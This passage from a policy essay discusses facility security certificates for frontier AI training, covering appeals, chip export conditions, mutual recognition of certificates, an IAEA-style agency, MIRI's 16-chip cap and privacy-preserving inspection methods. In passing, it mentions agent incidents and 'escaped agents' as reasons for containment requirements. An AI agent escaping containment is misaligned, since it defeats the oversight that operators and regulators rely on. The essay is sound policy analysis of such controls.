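|---|---|---|
| Delaying a disfavoured company | Published criteria, a deadline and written reasons | Officials can keep finding small faults |
| Demanding changes to a model's answers | A law that limits conditions to security | Informal pressure leaves few records |
| Reading customers' data or research | Inspectors see only evidence about security | Some faults are hard to judge without more access |
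| Extending the rule to small developers | A minimum threshold in the law | Better algorithms may create a real need to lower it |
| Excluding staff for their opinions | Written grounds and an independent appeal | Some evidence may be secret |

Appeals have to be quick to be useful. A company whose 100,000 idle chips cost it $4.32 million a day could lose more than $700 million during a six-month court case, so it might give in to an improper demand even if it expected to win. An existing certificate that is up for renewal should stay valid until a judge decides, unless the regulator shows that the weights are in immediate danger. For a new site, a court could order an independent assessor to decide within weeks. Approving the application automatically after a missed deadline would protect the company but could put a model in an unsafe building.

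An independent board would make it harder for one official to abuse the certificate. Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandatory scheme in which a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, oversees major enforcement decisions. Staggered terms would make the board more independent, because a new president could not replace everyone at once. The board could still share the government's hostility towards a company, so it should not replace the courts.

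A narrow rule is also more likely to win support. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals, partly because the agent incidents showed that developers need better containment. That support would probably disappear if the certificate were also used to control what models may say or who may use them. Putting those controls in a separate licence, with its own vote in the legislature, would keep the dispute over them out of the debate on security.

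## Applying the requirement across borders

A national facility requirement applies only where the country's laws do. A developer might train abroad to avoid it, and a foreign developer might never be subject to it. If a laboratory in another country trains an equally dangerous model in a poorly guarded building, a criminal can steal that model instead, and certified sites at home would not prevent the theft.

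If the requirement applies to developers as well as facilities, an American company would have to use a certified facility in Malaysia just as it would in Texas. Foreign developers are harder to regulate, because the U.S. government has to either persuade their governments to cooperate or withhold something they need, such as chips.

### How likely developers are to move

Computing work already crosses borders easily. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad, including in Southeast Asia, when American export law kept them from importing the chips. They had a much stronger motive than a facility requirement would create, because they had no other legal way to use those chips in quantity. The requirement would only make a training run slower and more expensive. In the earlier examples, a 20% rise in rent added $25 million to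 a run's cost, while a 90-day wait for a certificate cost a cluster's owner $389 million. Slow certification is therefore more likely than the standard itself to send companies abroad.

A developer that moves abroad still needs chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, an independent brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Belfield writes that chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that wanted to host relocated runs would have to keep buying them. Power is less of an obstacle for now. Many countries could supply the 100 megawatts needed for the 100,000-chip cluster, but few could easily supply the 5 gigawatts that Belfield projects for a run in 2030.

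The leading American developers would have to move their headquarters to escape a law that applied to them wherever they operated, which seems unlikely. They could more easily put new clusters abroad and lobby to have them exempted. In July 2026 the United States let approved companies in the United Arab Emirates, including Amazon and xAI, import AI chips without licences (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts many shipments to American companies if the exporter reports them, regardless of how well those companies protect their models.

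An American requirement would not cover Chinese developers, wherever they trained. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for almost nine clusters of 100,000. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China developed its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He has a political interest in that judgement, and slower chips can still train a large model if a developer has enough of them.

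### Selling chips only to certified facilities

The United States could, without a treaty, require foreign data centers to be certified before they can buy advanced chips. The abandoned validated end-user scheme similarly offered chips in return for promises about security. American law already required licences for about 40 countries before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so officials could add the condition to the existing licensing procedure.

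Two clauses in the November rule are worth copying. The first counts linked data centers as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the second, which applies the rule when a site changes its use after the original sale. Without similar clauses, a buyer could divide a cluster among several sites or resell the chips to an uncertified one. The rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies, equivalent to about 750 H100s, is far lower than a facility requirement needs. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

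Once chips have been delivered, the seller can only refuse to send more. Enforcement can also be slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Host countries could help by collecting their own records. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

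American policy has also been unstable beyond the Diffusion Rule. The government removed licence requirements for the Emirates in July 2026 and imposed new ones in November, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A foreign operator deciding whether to build a shielded data center would reasonably doubt that the condition would last as long as the building.

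### Recognising allies' certificates

Allied countries could instead accept one another's certificates. An American developer could then run a covered model at a British-certified site without a second inspection. Belfield expects multinational companies to want such harmonisation, because otherwise they would have to give slightly different information to a dozen regulators. He also thinks the RAND security levels could become a shared scale. No country appears to issue a suitable certificate yet, so allies would have to agree on a standard first.

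The danger is that one lenient country weakens protection for everyone. In the earlier example, 30 sites with a 1% yearly risk each gave a 26% chance of at least one theft. If ten of those sites were in a country with weaker inspections and had a 3% risk each, the chance would be:

1 − (0.99²⁰ × 0.97¹⁰) ≈ 40%

Each country should be able to observe its partners' inspections and quickly suspend recognition of their certifications. Recognition is easier at SL3, where the likely thieves are criminals and insiders. At SL4 and above, the thief may be a government, and weights stored in an allied country are within reach of that country's courts and intelligence agencies. At those levels, a developer's home government would probably want its own inspectors to take part.

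### An international agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would develop common standards, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Its auditors might eventually enter data centers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to a country unless the agency had found its national rules compliant. The agreement copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

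The chip agreement would need only a few active members at first, since the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from six companies. He expects members to cut off "compute havens", countries that attract developers by ignoring the rules, because havens would undercut the members' security and industries.

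Belfield acknowledges that the agreement has serious drawbacks. It would encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute, and chip-making outside the group. Countries without their own rules, such as Saudi Arabia, might resent that some countries may buy chips and others may not. He also thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

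Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that training requires enormous physical equipment, which inspectors can monitor. This reply works well for detecting large runs, but less well for detecting theft. An inspector can notice stolen uranium by weighing what remains, but can't detect the theft of model weights by checking the original file, because copying leaves it unchanged.

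| Arrangement | Why a country would join | Who would inspect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only for certified sites | Access to chips | The exporting country or assessors it trusts | Chips already sold or made elsewhere |
| Mutual recognition | Lower costs for its companies | Each country's own assessors | The most lenient member |
| Agency and chip agreement | Access to chips and a say in the standard | National regulators, checked by the agency | Years of negotiation, probably without China |

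A government could start with the first two and use them to build the third. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on an approach to inspections, so a country that waited for an international agency might leave several generations of its own AI models unprotected.

### A cap of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter plan in 2025. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, member countries would gather their AI chips into a smaller number of declared data centers, where monitors could check that owners used them only for permitted work. An unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total at the time.

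One critic argued that this cap was too low, because a 16-chip site running at half its peak speed would need nearly two thousand years to match the largest training runs of the day. The arithmetic is correct:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,980 years

One of the drafters replied that 8-bit arithmetic would double the chips' speed and cut the time to about 990 years. More importantly, the agreement would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the critic's figure. Sixteen chips could reach that limit in about four years, or two with 8-bit arithmetic. The critic preferred a cap of about 64 chips, which could reach the limit in one year, or six months with 8-bit arithmetic.

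The critic's cap allowed for algorithms to improve tenfold over about 50 years. If they improved threefold each year, as assumed earlier, that allowance would run out in just over two years unless the agreement also slowed research. The cap therefore makes sense for an agreement meant to hold back AI development for decades.

A facility requirement has a different aim, since it lets developers train models of any size in secure buildings. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, registration could start at about 8,000 chips, 500 times the MIRI cap. Universities and ordinary businesses could then keep their small clusters without foreign monitoring.

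### Inspectors in a building meant to keep them out

An SL4 or SL5 facility is designed to stop foreign intelligence agencies, and an inspector sent by a foreign government might work for one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the general problem a "transparency-security tradeoff". Even disclosing a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information.

Countries have faced this conflict before. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

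Much of the conflict disappears if foreign inspectors do not have to judge the defences. They need to know where the chips are and how much work they do to check that large runs happen only at declared sites. Judging whether a site could stop a thief would also require its alarm plans, staff lists and known weaknesses, which are what a thief wants. The host country's own assessors could judge the defences instead. Other governments would have to trust them, but the host has a strong reason to be strict because a theft would harm its own developer first. Belfield describes a similar choice about institutions. The agency he proposes would monitor companies and facilities, whereas a rival 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions, as international aviation bodies do.

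The table lists several methods that could limit what visitors learn. The last comes from Belfield, and the rest come from the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

| Method | How it limits what inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Both sides review a test program, which runs on the hidden model and reveals only the result | Recent chips support it, but it probably would not stop every state |
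| Added power and bandwidth meters | They record energy and traffic, not the content of the work | Needs no new AI chips, but rivals would have to trust the meters |
| Checks built into future chips | The chip confirms agreed facts and hides everything else | A few years to develop and install widely enough |
| Neutral data centers | Rivals jointly build and guard a site for sensitive checks | Depends on a political agreement |
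| Inspection of random racks | Visitors check only whether someone has tampered with the monitoring equipment | Easier once chips have unique identifiers |

Meters look the most promising for the near future, because a foreign device can be useful even if it can't send out much data. A meter that transmits one 100-byte reading a minute would need about 38,000 years to send a two-terabyte model. The meter could still contain a hidden radio, so both governments would have to examine the design and take apart randomly chosen units. A neutral data center is riskier for a leading model, since the developer would have to bring the weights into a building that a rival helped build. It would be safer for rerunning short samples of work on less valuable models.

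Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks could satisfy rival states. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", so a law drafted now should not depend on such checks. Allies could begin with meters and visits to a few racks, while rivals could begin with satellite monitoring and voluntary declarations.

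### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Bessent said the aim was partly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

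Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The announced results do not include inspections or a security standard for data centers.

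A treaty looks unlikely. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and China objected to the American chip rule issued three days earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

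The incident channel is a more realistic place to start. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other about them. A facility requirement could supply some of those reports, because operators would have to disclose break-ins and escaped agents to keep their certificates.

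The United States and China could also adopt separate facility requirements without inspecting each other. Each wants to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, so each gains from guarding its own sites even if the other does nothing. Neither could be sure that the other enforced its rule, and their intelligence agencies would presumably keep trying to steal models. But the two governments could compare standards without revealing how any one building is defended. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
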